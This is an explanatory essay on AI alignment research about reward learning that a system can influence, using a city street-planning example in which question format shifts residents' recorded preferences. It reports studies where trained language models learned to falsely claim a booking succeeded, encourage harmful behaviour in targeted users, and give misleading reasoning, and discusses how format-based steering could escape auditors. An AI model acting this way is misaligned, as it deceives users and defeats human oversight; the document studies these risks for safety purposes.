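| 0.3 | +0.4 | +0.2 | B |

Asking for ratings as well would add another equation, but also another unknown shift.

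Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result. They call the process that turns someone's reward function into behavior a planner, and show that any reward function fits any behavior under some planner, because a planner can produce the same behavior whatever the reward. Watching a person in more situations doesn't solve this, because the result holds even if the observer knows what that person would do in every situation.

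Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the silly ones, because some of the silliest are very simple. The resident might want nothing and just happen to answer this way, or her only goal might be to give exactly the answers she gives. Neither explanation takes much longer to describe than the answers themselves. A realistic account of her biases needs more detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The reversed theory from earlier, in which she systematically pursues what she least wants, is about as short as the realistic one.

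Armstrong and Mindermann prove the claims about silly explanations for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They argue informally that realistic explanations are longer, and call this a conjecture. The city would have difficulty even without the silly explanations, because those in the first three rows of the table are all believable and about equally simple, yet imply different answers about which plan is better.

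People infer each other's wishes and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which they didn't get from observing behavior alone. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that developers can reduce errors in a model of human behavior by adding detail to it or by learning it from data. But learning it from data requires normative assumptions too.

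With the right assumptions, an observer can learn a lot about people's preferences from their decisions. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider a doctor who treats patients for a heart attack when its probability exceeds some threshold. The threshold shows how she weighs treating a healthy patient against missing a sick one. With enough borderline cases, an observer can estimate it as precisely as they like, but obvious cases don't help because any sensible doctor would decide them the same way. This can work even if she ignores some of the test results, provided the observer knows roughly what kinds of rule she might be using.

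Their method recovers the trade-off behind one kind of decision. If the doctor's answers to a matching question implied a different threshold, watching her treat more patients wouldn't show which threshold better reflects her values. The city could decide between choosing and matching by accepting one of the arguments for either format. If it instead pools equal numbers of labels from each format, the fitted gap between A and B corresponds to a safety weight of about 0.59, which no one at the city chose.

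## When a system can influence the reward it is learning

In the street-planning example, the city decides how to question its residents. It could leave that decision to the AI system that proposes the plans, and the system might learn what kinds of question are most useful. But if the system's reward also depends on the residents' answers, it can raise that reward by asking in whatever way produces favorable answers.

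A system can influence the reward it is learning when it learns a reward function and pursues it at the same time, which researchers call learning online. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proposes learning online as a remedy for badly specified rewards, since a developer who can keep correcting a reward function doesn't have to get it right at the start. But Armstrong, Leike and colleagues show in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) that such a system may manipulate what it learns or avoid learning altogether.

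### A child who chooses which parent to ask

The main example is a child choosing between banking and medicine. The child asks one parent and adopts whichever career that parent names. Success comes more easily in banking, so a child who adopts banking as a goal will score 10, and a child who adopts medicine will score 1. The two scores measure success at different goals, so the higher score doesn't make banking the better career.

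Suppose the child knows that the mother will say banking and the father will say medicine. A child who wants a high score asks the mother. The child learns nothing from her answer, and the choice of whom to ask has in effect decided the career.

We need some notation to describe what went wrong. A history h is a complete record of what the child did and heard, such as asking the mother and hearing "banker". A policy π is a rule for what to do. An environment μ is one way the world might be, here what each parent would say. After each history, the learning process gives every candidate reward function R a probability, P(R | h).

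Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if the environment determines the reward function and the child's actions can only reveal it. There must be probabilities P(R | μ), which don't depend on anything the child does, such that for every history

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

In other words, the child works out which world this is, and the career follows from that.

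A weaker requirement is that no policy should shift the learned reward on average. Write e(h) for the average of the candidate reward functions after history h, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if

Σ_h P(h | π) e(h)

is the same for every policy π, both at the start and from any later point the child might reach. Otherwise it is riggable. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

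Whether the child's process meets these conditions depends on what the parents might say:

| What the parents would say | Chance of banking if the child asks the mother | Chance of banking if the child asks the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both the same career, with even odds on which | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Either career with even odds, independently of each other | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
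| Mother banking, father medicine | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

When the parents answer independently, the child can't make banking more likely by choosing whom to ask. But in some possible worlds, the mother would say banking and the father medicine. In such a world, the child would become certain of whichever career the parent they asked named. No fact about that world determines which career is right, so the process is influenceable.

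A system can still manipulate a learning process that is unriggable. In another of their examples, a coin toss determines whether a system plays white or black at chess, and the system normally earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns one if its opponent wins. The chance that it ends up with a reward for a white victory is one half whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. The system should still swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

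Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process gives the same average results as some uninfluenceable one, provided we allow enough possible environments. But the equivalent process can be strange. For the parents who answer independently, it implies that when both would say banking, the child's true reward is one and a half times the banking reward minus half the medical one, which few people would recognize as what the parents meant.

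### Accepting a loss under every candidate reward

Now suppose the child loses 1 point by asking the mother, whichever career is right. If the mother will say banking and the father will say medicine, the child still asks the mother, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point from asking the father. But asking her makes the child worse off under both candidate rewards, lowering the banking score from 10 to 9 and the medical score from 1 to 0.

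Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. A policy does this if some other policy is sure to score higher under every reward function the process could produce.

If the learning process is unriggable, an agent playing its best policy never chooses an option that is certain to score lower than an alternative under every candidate reward. Such an option also scores lower under any average of those rewards. The agent could profit from choosing it only by changing the average, which is impossible with an unriggable process.

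An agent with a riggable process has no such protection. The theorem is that a process is riggable if and only if some relabeling of its reward functions would make the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabeling replaces each candidate reward function with another and preserves mixtures, so a reward halfway between two candidates becomes one halfway between their replacements. For example, a relabeling could subtract a point from both rewards whenever the child asks the mother.

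Whether an agent with a riggable process accepts a guaranteed loss of reward depends on the payoffs. For any such process, there are payoffs for which it will, but the theorem doesn't imply that every such agent does. Without the 1-point charge, for example, the child loses nothing by asking the mother.

### What the agents did in a small grid

Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents on a version of this problem, using a standard trial-and-error method called Q-learning. The agent moves around a four-by-three grid. Money lies one square north of its starting point, a stethoscope one square south, the father one square west and the mother two squares east. Reaching the money gives a reward of 10 if the goal is banking, reaching the stethoscope gives a reward of 1 if the goal is medicine, and each move subtracts 0.1. An agent that hasn't asked either parent gives each goal half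 the weight.

The experimenters treated the mother's answer as the correct one. They compared the ordinary agent, which adopts the first answer it hears, with an agent that always takes its goal from what the mother would say:

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent learns to do | Score it expects | Its score by the mother's answer | Score of the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
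| Mother banking, father medicine | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both medicine | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either career, independently | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same career, with even odds on which | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother is certain to say banking, the ordinary agent wastes four moves walking to her and back. It makes the trip even though it could predict her answer, because the money counts in full only after it has heard her answer. Going straight to the money would score higher under either goal, so the agent is sacrificing reward with certainty.

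When both parents would say medicine, the agent avoids them, because asking would commit it to a goal that yields at most 1. If it doesn't ask, the money counts for half of 10, and subtracting 0.1 for the one move leaves 4.9. Under the correct goal, the money is worth nothing, so the agent's total reward is -0.1.

The agent with independent parents asks the father because he is closer. Half the time he agrees with the mother, and the agent averages 5.2. The other half, it pursues the wrong goal and gets −0.3, so its true average is 2.45. An engineer who looked only at the agents' expected scores would prefer the ordinary agent here, at 5.2 against 5.0, and would also prefer it when both parents would say medicine.

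### Making any process uninfluenceable

The better-behaved agent uses a construction that works for any learning process. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with an envelope. If we tell an agent to maximize the reward that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it can't influence that reward. If we tell it to maximize the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write its own. We could instead tell it to maximize the reward that someone would have written if we had never turned the agent on. The agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but it learns nothing from that note about what the person would have written.

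The formal version uses a fixed default policy π₀:

P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h).

For each way the world might be, we work out what history the default policy would have produced, then use the reward function the original process would have learned from that history. The agent's actual behavior isn't an input to this calculation, so it can't affect the result. In the grid, the default policy was to walk east to the mother.

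The result depends on the default. If the experimenters had made the agent walk to the father, his answer would have been the correct one and several scores in the table would change. The construction stops the agent from choosing a convenient parent, but the designer still has to choose one and justify the choice. The agent also needs to predict answers to questions it may never ask. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, so designers have to decide a great deal in advance.

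### Two question formats in place of two parents

Two question formats can play the same role as the two parents. In the city's example, a resident favors plan A 78.6% of the time when choosing but only 37.8% of the time when matching. Suppose the system asks one question, records the plan that the answer favors and carries it out. It earns 10 if that plan is B and 1 if it is A. Its average reward is then

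choice: 0.786 × 1 + 0.214 × 10 ≈ 2.9

matching: 0.378 × 1 + 0.622 × 10 ≈ 6.6.

The system gains about 3.7 by matching, although the resident is the same. This is the difference between the two payoffs, 9, multiplied by the difference in the chance of recording B, 0.408. The system doesn't have to lie or pressure anyone, and a conscientious official might ask either question.

The behavior from the grid appears here too. If asking a matching question took 3 points off the reward whichever plan won, the system would still ask it and would average 3.6 points. If the city allowed only choice questions, the system might not ask at all. With each plan's reward counting for half, it could carry out B for 5 points, compared with 2.9 from asking.

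Asking more people makes the problem worse. If the system recorded the majority view of a thousand residents, it would almost certainly record A by choice and B by matching, so the question format would determine whether its reward was about 1 or about 10. With a smaller sample, the format that usually gives the higher reward could still give the lower one by chance.

Research on preference reversals helps show when a choice of formats is riggable. People who favor the same option in both formats add equally to its support in each, so the difference in an option's support between formats equals the share of people who reverse in one direction minus the share who reverse in the other. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, leaving ties aside, a system rewarded for recording a preference for the $ bet could have recorded one about 39 percentage points more often by asking for selling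 prices than by offering a choice.

If procedure invariance held perfectly, the formats would always agree and the process would be uninfluenceable. If random error produced conflicts equally often in both directions, the process would be influenceable but not riggable. Systematic reversals make it riggable because they occur more often in one direction than the other.

Equal numbers of reversals in each direction are reassuring only if the system can't tell people apart. Suppose 40% of residents favor A in both formats, 40% favor B in both, and the other 20% split evenly between the two kinds of reversal. Using the same format for everyone records B half the time. A system that could predict how each person would reverse could ask each person who reverses in the format where they favor B. It would then record B 60% of the time and raise its average reward from 5.5 to 6.4. The definition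 of unriggable learning applies from every later point as well as from the start because a process that is unriggable at the start can become riggable once the system knows something about the person.

### Treating answers as evidence

The system could instead treat an answer as evidence about what the resident wants, and account for how each format affects people. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) calls this direct learning and lists it alongside the counterfactual construction as a way to make learning uninfluenceable.

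Suppose the system thinks that half of residents really favor each plan, and that they answer as follows (these figures are invented too):

| | Answer favors A when choosing | Answer favors A when matching |
|---|---|---|
| Residents who really favor A | 95% | 60% |
| Residents who really favor B | 60% | 15% |

Matching would still produce many more answers for B. But the system expects that, so an answer for B under matching raises its estimated probability that the resident really favors B only from 50% to 68%. The same answer under choice is more surprising and raises the estimate to 89%. The estimate averaged over the answers the resident might give stays at 50% in both formats. So the system can't expect to push its beliefs towards B by picking a format, and its only reason to prefer one is that it might be more informative.

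As with the city's conflicting weights, the answers alone don't reveal what residents really favor, so the designer has to supply the percentages in the table. If those percentages are wrong, the system may draw the wrong conclusion or ignore a legitimate correction. Everitt and Hutter's group also point out that even a system honestly trying to learn what people want can cause harm, for example by interrogating them forcefully.

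### Reading incentives off a causal diagram

Riggability concerns what a system learns on average. A related idea asks which things in the world a system could profit from controlling. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, answer this with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects and separate nodes represent the system's decision and its reward. A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if and only if it contains a path

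decision → X → reward.

A system has an incentive to control X if changing only the effect of its best decision on X would change the expected reward. In the city's example, the best decision is to ask a matching question. If we replace only the recorded answer with the one that a choice question would have produced, the average reward falls from 6.6 to 2.9, so the system has an incentive to control the record. It has no incentive to control the resident's values, because we assumed that neither question changes them.

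Their own example is a recommender system that earns reward for clicks. The posts it shows can change users' opinions, which affect what they click on, so the system may earn more reward by making users more emotional or more predictable. They propose rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, so that changing those opinions no longer helps. The city could similarly reward its system based on a prediction of what residents would have answered in a format fixed beforehand.

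Such a redesign works only if the prediction leaves out the effects of influence. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) warn in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, an earlier version of this work, that removing the incentive to control one variable achieves little if another variable acts as a proxy for it. A click model trained on users who had already seen a stream of polarizing posts would include the influence of those posts in its predictions. They suggest training the model on people who have seen only one post each.

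A diagram can rule out an incentive, but it can't establish that one exists or how strong it is, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another. The route from the answer to the reward also matters. A system that treats answers as evidence benefits from good answers only because they help it choose a better plan, so every path from the answer to its reward passes through its later decisions. But when the recorded answer determines which reward counts, another path bypasses those decisions, and the system can benefit from the answer without learning anything from it.

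### When the person's values change

So far, the resident's values have stayed the same while the record of them changed. A system might also change the values themselves. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by giving a person several possible reward functions and letting the system's actions move the person from one to another.

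In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but once he believes, he rates each further one at +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, three exposures total +100, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. The later ratings are sincere, so checking whether the system recorded them correctly wouldn't reveal a problem.

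There is no neutral way to judge the result. The best policy under Bob's original reward function is never to show him such material, even if he becomes a believer, while the best policy under his new one is always to show it, even if he stops believing. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no policy is best under every reward function the person might come to have.

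They define influence by comparison with a system that does nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best for that objective makes the person's reward function develop differently than it would have under inaction. They compare eight objectives and find weaknesses in all of them, including these four:

| What the system aims for | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
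| High ratings from the person at each moment | It converts Bob, because his later ratings outweigh the first |
| A high rating from the person at the end | It converts Bob even if it plans only one step ahead |
| A high rating by the person's original standards | It keeps Bob a believer if he started as one |
| A result at least as good as inaction by every standard the person might have | It may be unable to do anything, as in Bob's case |

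Using someone's original standards doesn't prevent influence either. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition will encourage him to write, which will change him into someone who wishes he had not been encouraged.

These are toy examples in which we know all of a person's possible reward functions and what would have happened if the system had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues argue that uncertainty about either would only make the problem harder. They also don't think all influence is bad, since people use tutors and therapists to change.

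### Changing the record and changing the person

Asking again later in the original format can help distinguish a changed record from a changed preference. If matching affected only the record, the resident will still choose plan A as often as before. Bob's preference has changed, so he will ask for conspiracy theories whatever the question format.

Both kinds of change appear in work on language models. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tries to change only people's answers. It uses training and interface design to make their comparisons fit the learning algorithm's assumptions, while aiming to leave their underlying reward function alone. This can make the learned reward more accurate if the developer has the right reward function in mind, but it also shows that developers can deliberately use an interface to alter answers. *Large Language Models Should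 Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of the other kind, which it calls "preference laundering". A system gradually shifts what its users want towards its own objectives, and then appears to be serving their wishes.

The distinction is less clear when people construct their preferences while answering. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) regard asking people what they want as an intervention in how their preferences form. A matching question might lead a resident who had never thought about street design to see it as a trade-off between safety and convenience, and then to choose B the following week. The question would have shaped both the record and the preference, and there would be no earlier preference to compare them with.

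We can decide whether a process is riggable without knowing whether the question distorted a preference or helped to create it. In either case, if matching leads to B more often than choosing does, the system can gain by using matching questions. Uninfluenceable learning is harder to achieve if the question helped to create the preference, because it needs some fact for the answers to reveal. The counterfactual construction can supply one, namely what the resident would have said if the city had asked in its default format. But that fact depends on the city's choice of format as well as on the resident.

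## Could an AI system steer recorded values by choosing its questions?

The city's system would earn more by asking matching questions, but AI systems don't always do what would pay. For a system to steer which values get recorded, five things have to be true of it at once:

1. Question formats shift people's answers in predictable directions.
2. The system can predict those shifts or learn them by trial and error.
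3. The system chooses the format.
4. Its training or objective favors some recorded values over others.
5. Nothing that happens later corrects the shift.

No experiment has shown an AI system learning to choose question formats to steer recorded values. Researchers have found evidence for each condition, but in different systems, and some of it is much stronger than the rest.

### Do formats shift answers predictably?

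Before running their experiments, Lichtenstein and Slovic predicted which way people's prices would differ from their choices, and the direction has held up for fifty years. Smaller changes to a question have less dependable effects. The most direct test on feedback for training AI is *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, which Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues released in 2025 and revised in 2026.

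The researchers taught people the scoring of a driving game similar to the delivery game in Knox and colleagues' study, then had them compare pairs of short clips. Everyone learned the same scoring and was randomly assigned to a version of the task. They tried to move people towards one of the two rules from that study, partial return (the points a clip earns) or regret (how far it falls short of the best possible driving).

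In the first experiment, 39 people saw each clip's partial return, 43 saw its regret and 42 saw neither. Nobody told them to use the figures, but the answers of each group that saw figures moved significantly towards the corresponding rule. A developer couldn't normally show people these figures, because calculating them requires the reward function the developer is trying to learn.

In the second experiment, people learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practiced using it, with ten people in each group. Both groups' answers again moved significantly towards the rule they had learned. The researchers then repeated the training with new groups of ten, who judged clips from a different game about a spaceship. This time, only the training in partial return had an effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people.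 Untrained people's answers were also already fairly close to the regret rule, which left less room for improvement.

The remaining experiments changed only the question. The comparison groups saw "Which path do you prefer?"

| Game | Question | Rule it was meant to favor | Effect on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary roads (9 people per group) | "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Partial return | Small but significant shift towards it |
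| Ordinary roads (9 people per group) | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | No significant shift |
| Tunnels with random exits (10 people per group) | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | No significant shift |
| Tunnels with random exits (10 people per group) | "Which path do you prefer to start with?" | Expected outcome | No significant shift towards it, but a significant one towards regret |

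The tunnels separate good decisions from good luck. A driver far from the destination is right to enter one, even if the vehicle happens to come out somewhere worse. Unlike the regret rule, the expected-outcome rule counts that bad luck against the clip. The last question was meant to make people think about where the vehicle ended up, but it made them judge the decision instead.

With nine or ten people in a group, one or two unusual participants could create or hide a shift. The statistical tests compare individual answers, which probably makes the results look firmer than they are. Still, the wording experiments are a reason to doubt that anyone can reliably predict the effect of a new question, because researchers designed a question to push people one way and it pushed them in a different direction. A system that could try thousands of wordings and keep the ones that worked would have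 less need to predict their effects. It could also switch between asking people to choose and asking them to set prices, where the direction of the shift is better known.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted to improve reward learning, and they mostly succeeded. In most of their experiments, reward functions learned from the influenced answers led to nearly optimal driving more often. One exception was the group trained in partial return on the original game, whose answers fitted the rule better but produced worse rewards. An interface can therefore make answers fit the rule better without making them more useful, and a developer who checked only the fit would miss this.

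### Can a system predict the shift?

Language models can predict many survey answers. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, received the demographic backgrounds of real respondents and answered in their place. Its answers had a similar distribution to theirs and similar correlations between questions. Later work found that models did worst on socially sensitive topics, where they tended towards socially acceptable answers. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) uses AI personas both to predict a real user's answers and to choose the next question. On real users' data, this method predicted the remaining answers better than a standard method of adaptive testing.

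Predicting how an answer would change in another format is harder than predicting the answer itself, and models' own answers can be a poor guide to the change. People tend to agree with whatever is on a questionnaire, a habit known as acquiescence bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested five models for this habit and found that they instead leaned towards "no", whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. In English, turning a neutral choice between A and B into a yes-or-no question increased the answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. A system that used these models as stand-ins for people would have predicted the wrong shift. The models are now old, and newer ones may be closer to people.

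*Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses* (2025) also reports that simulated respondents vary less than real ones and that accuracy differs from person to person. That would limit a system trying to pick a different format for each resident. It matters much less if the system uses the same format for everyone, because it then needs only the average effect.

An AI system could learn the average effect of question format without any theory of human psychology. In the city's example, residents favor plan B in 21.4% of choices and 62.2% of matching answers. If the system asked 20 questions in each format, it should find B favored about four times in the choices and twelve times in the matching answers. The chance that matching would not favor B more often than choice is below 1%. Real format effects are often smaller than this invented one, but a system with thousands of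 users could detect much smaller effects.

In work published in 2020, researchers trained a neural network to imitate people's choices in simple tasks, then trained a second system against it to push those choices towards a target. The second system also steered real people in three experiments. It influenced what people did rather than how they reported their values, but a system that had learned how people answer questions could use the same two steps to steer their answers.

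### Who chooses the format?

The developer usually chooses the questions. Lambert describes the choice between rankings and ratings as the largest decision in collecting preference data, and developers make it before anyone answers a question. A reward model trained on a finished dataset cannot affect how the questions were presented. The argument that an AI system could steer recorded values by choosing its questions therefore fails for most of the preference data behind current chatbots.

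Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), however, suggest in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that a robot should pick the type of feedback it expects to be most informative. In their simulations, demonstrations taught the robot a lot at first but soon added little, while comparisons were slower but eventually taught it more. Kaufmann and colleagues note that the best type also depends on how reliable the person is, which can change as an annotator tires, so a system might benefit from adjusting the format throughout the session.

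AI interviewers have so far had less freedom than this. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) describes one that conducted a 123-question survey by voice in about half an hour. These interviewers can shuffle the order of questions and answers, and can ask again when an answer is unclear. None of the three voice studies the paper reviews reported an interviewer inventing questions or asking them out of order. But the instructions developers give an interviewer can greatly change the questions it generates. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* cites a study in which AI phone interviewers got more complete answers than web forms but were more likely to ask leading questions.

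Personal assistants probably have the most control. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* recommends that assistants learn what users want by asking clarifying questions and presenting options during a conversation. Nobody fixes the format of these questions in advance. An assistant planning a trip can ask whether the user wants the cheaper hotel or the quieter one, or how much extra she would pay for quiet. If it stores the answer as a preference and uses it for later trips, it has chosen the question format and recorded a value in the same conversation.

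### Why would a system favor some answers?

A learner that chooses questions for the information they provide gets no extra reward for any particular answer. The city's system favored B only because we assumed that B gave it ten times as much reward. Real systems could come to favor certain answers too if their reward depends on how well they satisfy recorded preferences, since some preferences are easier to satisfy. The travel assistant, for example, would get better reviews for its bookings if users had said they cared about price, which it can compare exactly, than if they had said they cared about quiet.

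The best-known evidence that training can teach a model to influence its own feedback comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the booking tool failed when the model tried to book a ticket. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to talk users out of the trip. In another, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement. These habits appeared within a few rounds of training, and larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar ones.

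When only 2% of the simulated therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model also learned to recognize them from their descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. With the same kind of targeting, the city's system could ask each resident in the format where that resident favors B.

The evidence is fairly indirect. Users gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings throughout, and the model influenced them through its replies but never chose how to ask for their opinion. Its reward also usually came immediately, whereas a recorded preference benefits the system only when the system later acts on it. The reward was delayed in one setting, where users were considering something risky, such as trying smoking, and those who went ahead rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks. But when Williams and colleagues trained over as many as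 ten steps, they saw no significant increase in harmful behavior compared with one or two steps, and training became unstable. They expect better methods to remove this obstacle. Learning to ask a well-chosen question would be harder still if the benefit came weeks later.

Simulated users may also be easier to please than real ones. Williams and colleagues cite a study from the same year in which feedback training led models to mislead human annotators into approving wrong answers to factual and coding questions. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), real people discussed financial decisions with a chatbot. They moved to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases when the chatbot was manipulative and 28.3% when it was neutral. That experiment shows that a model can manipulate people when its designers set it up to, but not that it would learn to do so from its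 reward.

A system might not act on an incentive it has. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists possible reasons, including too little data, too little training, and settling on a strategy that is merely good enough. The city's system might never try a matching question, in which case it would never learn that matching questions help it meet its objective.

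### Would anything correct the shift?

Developers can't detect a format's effect from a dataset collected only in that format. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) makes a similar point about the order of options. People tend to favor the answer they see first, but developers can't diagnose this from simple preference labels without making extra assumptions or deliberately varying the order. They often do vary the order, because they know about the problem and doing so takes almost no effort, but they rarely ask the same question in two formats.

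Williams and colleagues tried two ways of correcting what their models had learned. Mixing standard safety data into the training had little effect, even when it made up three quarters of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, though, this filtering stopped the model from lying about the ticket but led it to talk users out of the trip, which is harder to object to. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often found no difference between the manipulative models and the original, and they found none when only 2% of the therapy users rewarded bad advice.

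Steering through question formats would be even harder for a filter to catch, because neither a choice question nor a matching question is harmful in itself. An auditor could read every question the city's system had asked and find nothing wrong with any of them. To detect the steering, she would have to notice that the system asked matching questions far more often than it had reason to.

Format effects have a weakness as a means of steering, because anyone can detect them by asking some of the same people in another way, without access to the system or its training. People may also notice that a decision doesn't suit them. If the city builds plan B and residents find the street dangerous, they will complain, whatever they wrote in the blank. But complaints correct the decision slowly and incompletely, since residents would never see plan A, and those who had no firm view may come to accept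 whichever plan they get. Complaints work better for a travel assistant, whose user finds out on the first night how noisy the hotel is.

### Deliberate steering and learned habits

A system that met all five conditions could steer on purpose. Carroll, Chan and colleagues say a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective. They also cite a more specific test from criminal law: a system intends a result if it had alternatives, could observe whether the result occurred, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefited from it. The city's system would pass if it had worked out that a matching question would favor B and asked one for that reason.

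Reading the system's written reasoning may not reveal this steering. When Williams and colleagues let their trained models reason before replying, the models almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, although nobody had trained them to write such reasoning. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and caution that the text may not reflect how the model reached its reply. A system that steered by question format would have better excuses. It could write that matching makes people consider costs they would otherwise neglect, as Persson and colleagues argue in good faith about health spending.

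Steering could also develop without a plan. Training that strengthens whatever earned a high reward will make a system ask more matching questions if those tend to precede high rewards. The system from the 20-question example needs only a running average for each format. It doesn't represent residents' values, the record or the connection between them, so its reasoning contains no aim to steer. Williams and colleagues' models learned by this kind of selection among randomly varied replies. If steering by question format ever appears in practice, it seems more likely to start this way than with a plan, because this requires less of the system.

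### Drift in a system that only wants information

A system can also distort the record when its reward doesn't depend on which answer people give, so the fourth condition isn't met. This can happen if it chooses questions for the information they provide but assumes procedure invariance, meaning that people's preferences don't depend on how they are asked. It will then treat disagreement within a format as a sign that the format is unreliable, and prefer formats in which answers mostly favor one option.

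Suppose the city's system considers it equally likely that residents really favor A or B. It assumes that an answer in any format is right with some probability a, and it has estimated a for each format from how often people agreed with the majority about similar plans. The information it expects from one answer, in bits, is

1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a).

This is 0 if a is one half, when the answer is no better than a coin toss, and 1 if the answer is always right. In the city's example, 78.6% of people agree with the majority when choosing and 62.2% when matching, so the formula gives 0.25 bits for a choice and 0.04 for a matching answer. A choice remains more informative however confident the system becomes, so it asks only choice questions. If eight of the first ten residents choose A, it calculates odds of about 2,450 to 1 that residents really favor A.

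A system that earned more from B would have asked only matching questions and recorded B. The system that selects questions for the information they provide records A just as confidently, but which option it records doesn't depend on anyone's interests. In the Israeli road-safety problem, 67% of people chose the safer program, while 96% of matching answers favored the cheaper one. The same formula gives 0.09 bits for choosing and 0.76 for matching, so this system would ask matching questions and record a preference for saving money.

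Because of a mistaken assumption about how people answer, such a system doesn't expect either format to move its beliefs in a particular direction. It therefore calculates that it isn't influencing anything, and an engineer who examined it for an incentive to steer would find none.

Nobody seems to have tested this exactly, but experiments have shown parts of it. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated robot that could ask a person to demonstrate a task, compare two routes or stop the robot when it went wrong. The robot chose the format it expected to be most informative, given how reliable it assumed people were in each. Demonstrations were most informative when people were reliable, and comparisons were most informative when they were not. When people were good at comparing and bad at demonstrating,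 a robot that assumed they were equally good at everything asked for the wrong kind of feedback and learned less. In a study with seven people, who had to demonstrate routes using slippery controls, estimating each format's reliability from data helped most when the robot could choose what to ask for.

Estimating reliability works well against random error but can't represent a constant bias. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, it helped when the simulated people were short-sighted but made no difference when they were too optimistic. In the city's example, it led the system to ask only choice questions.

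In *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) studied the choice of questions within one format. Simulated people decided whether to accept gambles in which they could win or lose money. The learner assumed that these people followed expected utility theory, and each time it asked about the most informative of 200 gambles. When the assumption was right, it learned faster than with random questions. When the simulated people instead followed prospect theory, which describes real choices better, it predicted their answers worse than a learner that asked random questions. The damage was generally greater when the assumption was further from the truth, and smaller when the learner allowed for noisier answers.

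A wrong model does more harm when the learner chooses its own questions, because the model then also determines which data the learner sees. Random questions will include some that the model handles badly, but a learner that picks its own may avoid those or concentrate on a few that mislead it. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* found signs of this with real users. Picking the most informative next question worked best when the system could ask only a few. With more questions, a list fixed in advance could do better, apparently because the system had matched the user too early to the wrong type of person.

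### How steering differs from persuasion

AI systems can also change recorded values by arguing with people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers and world championship debaters in nearly 19,000 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive, mainly because they could produce more information more quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match a system limited to human writing speed and length.

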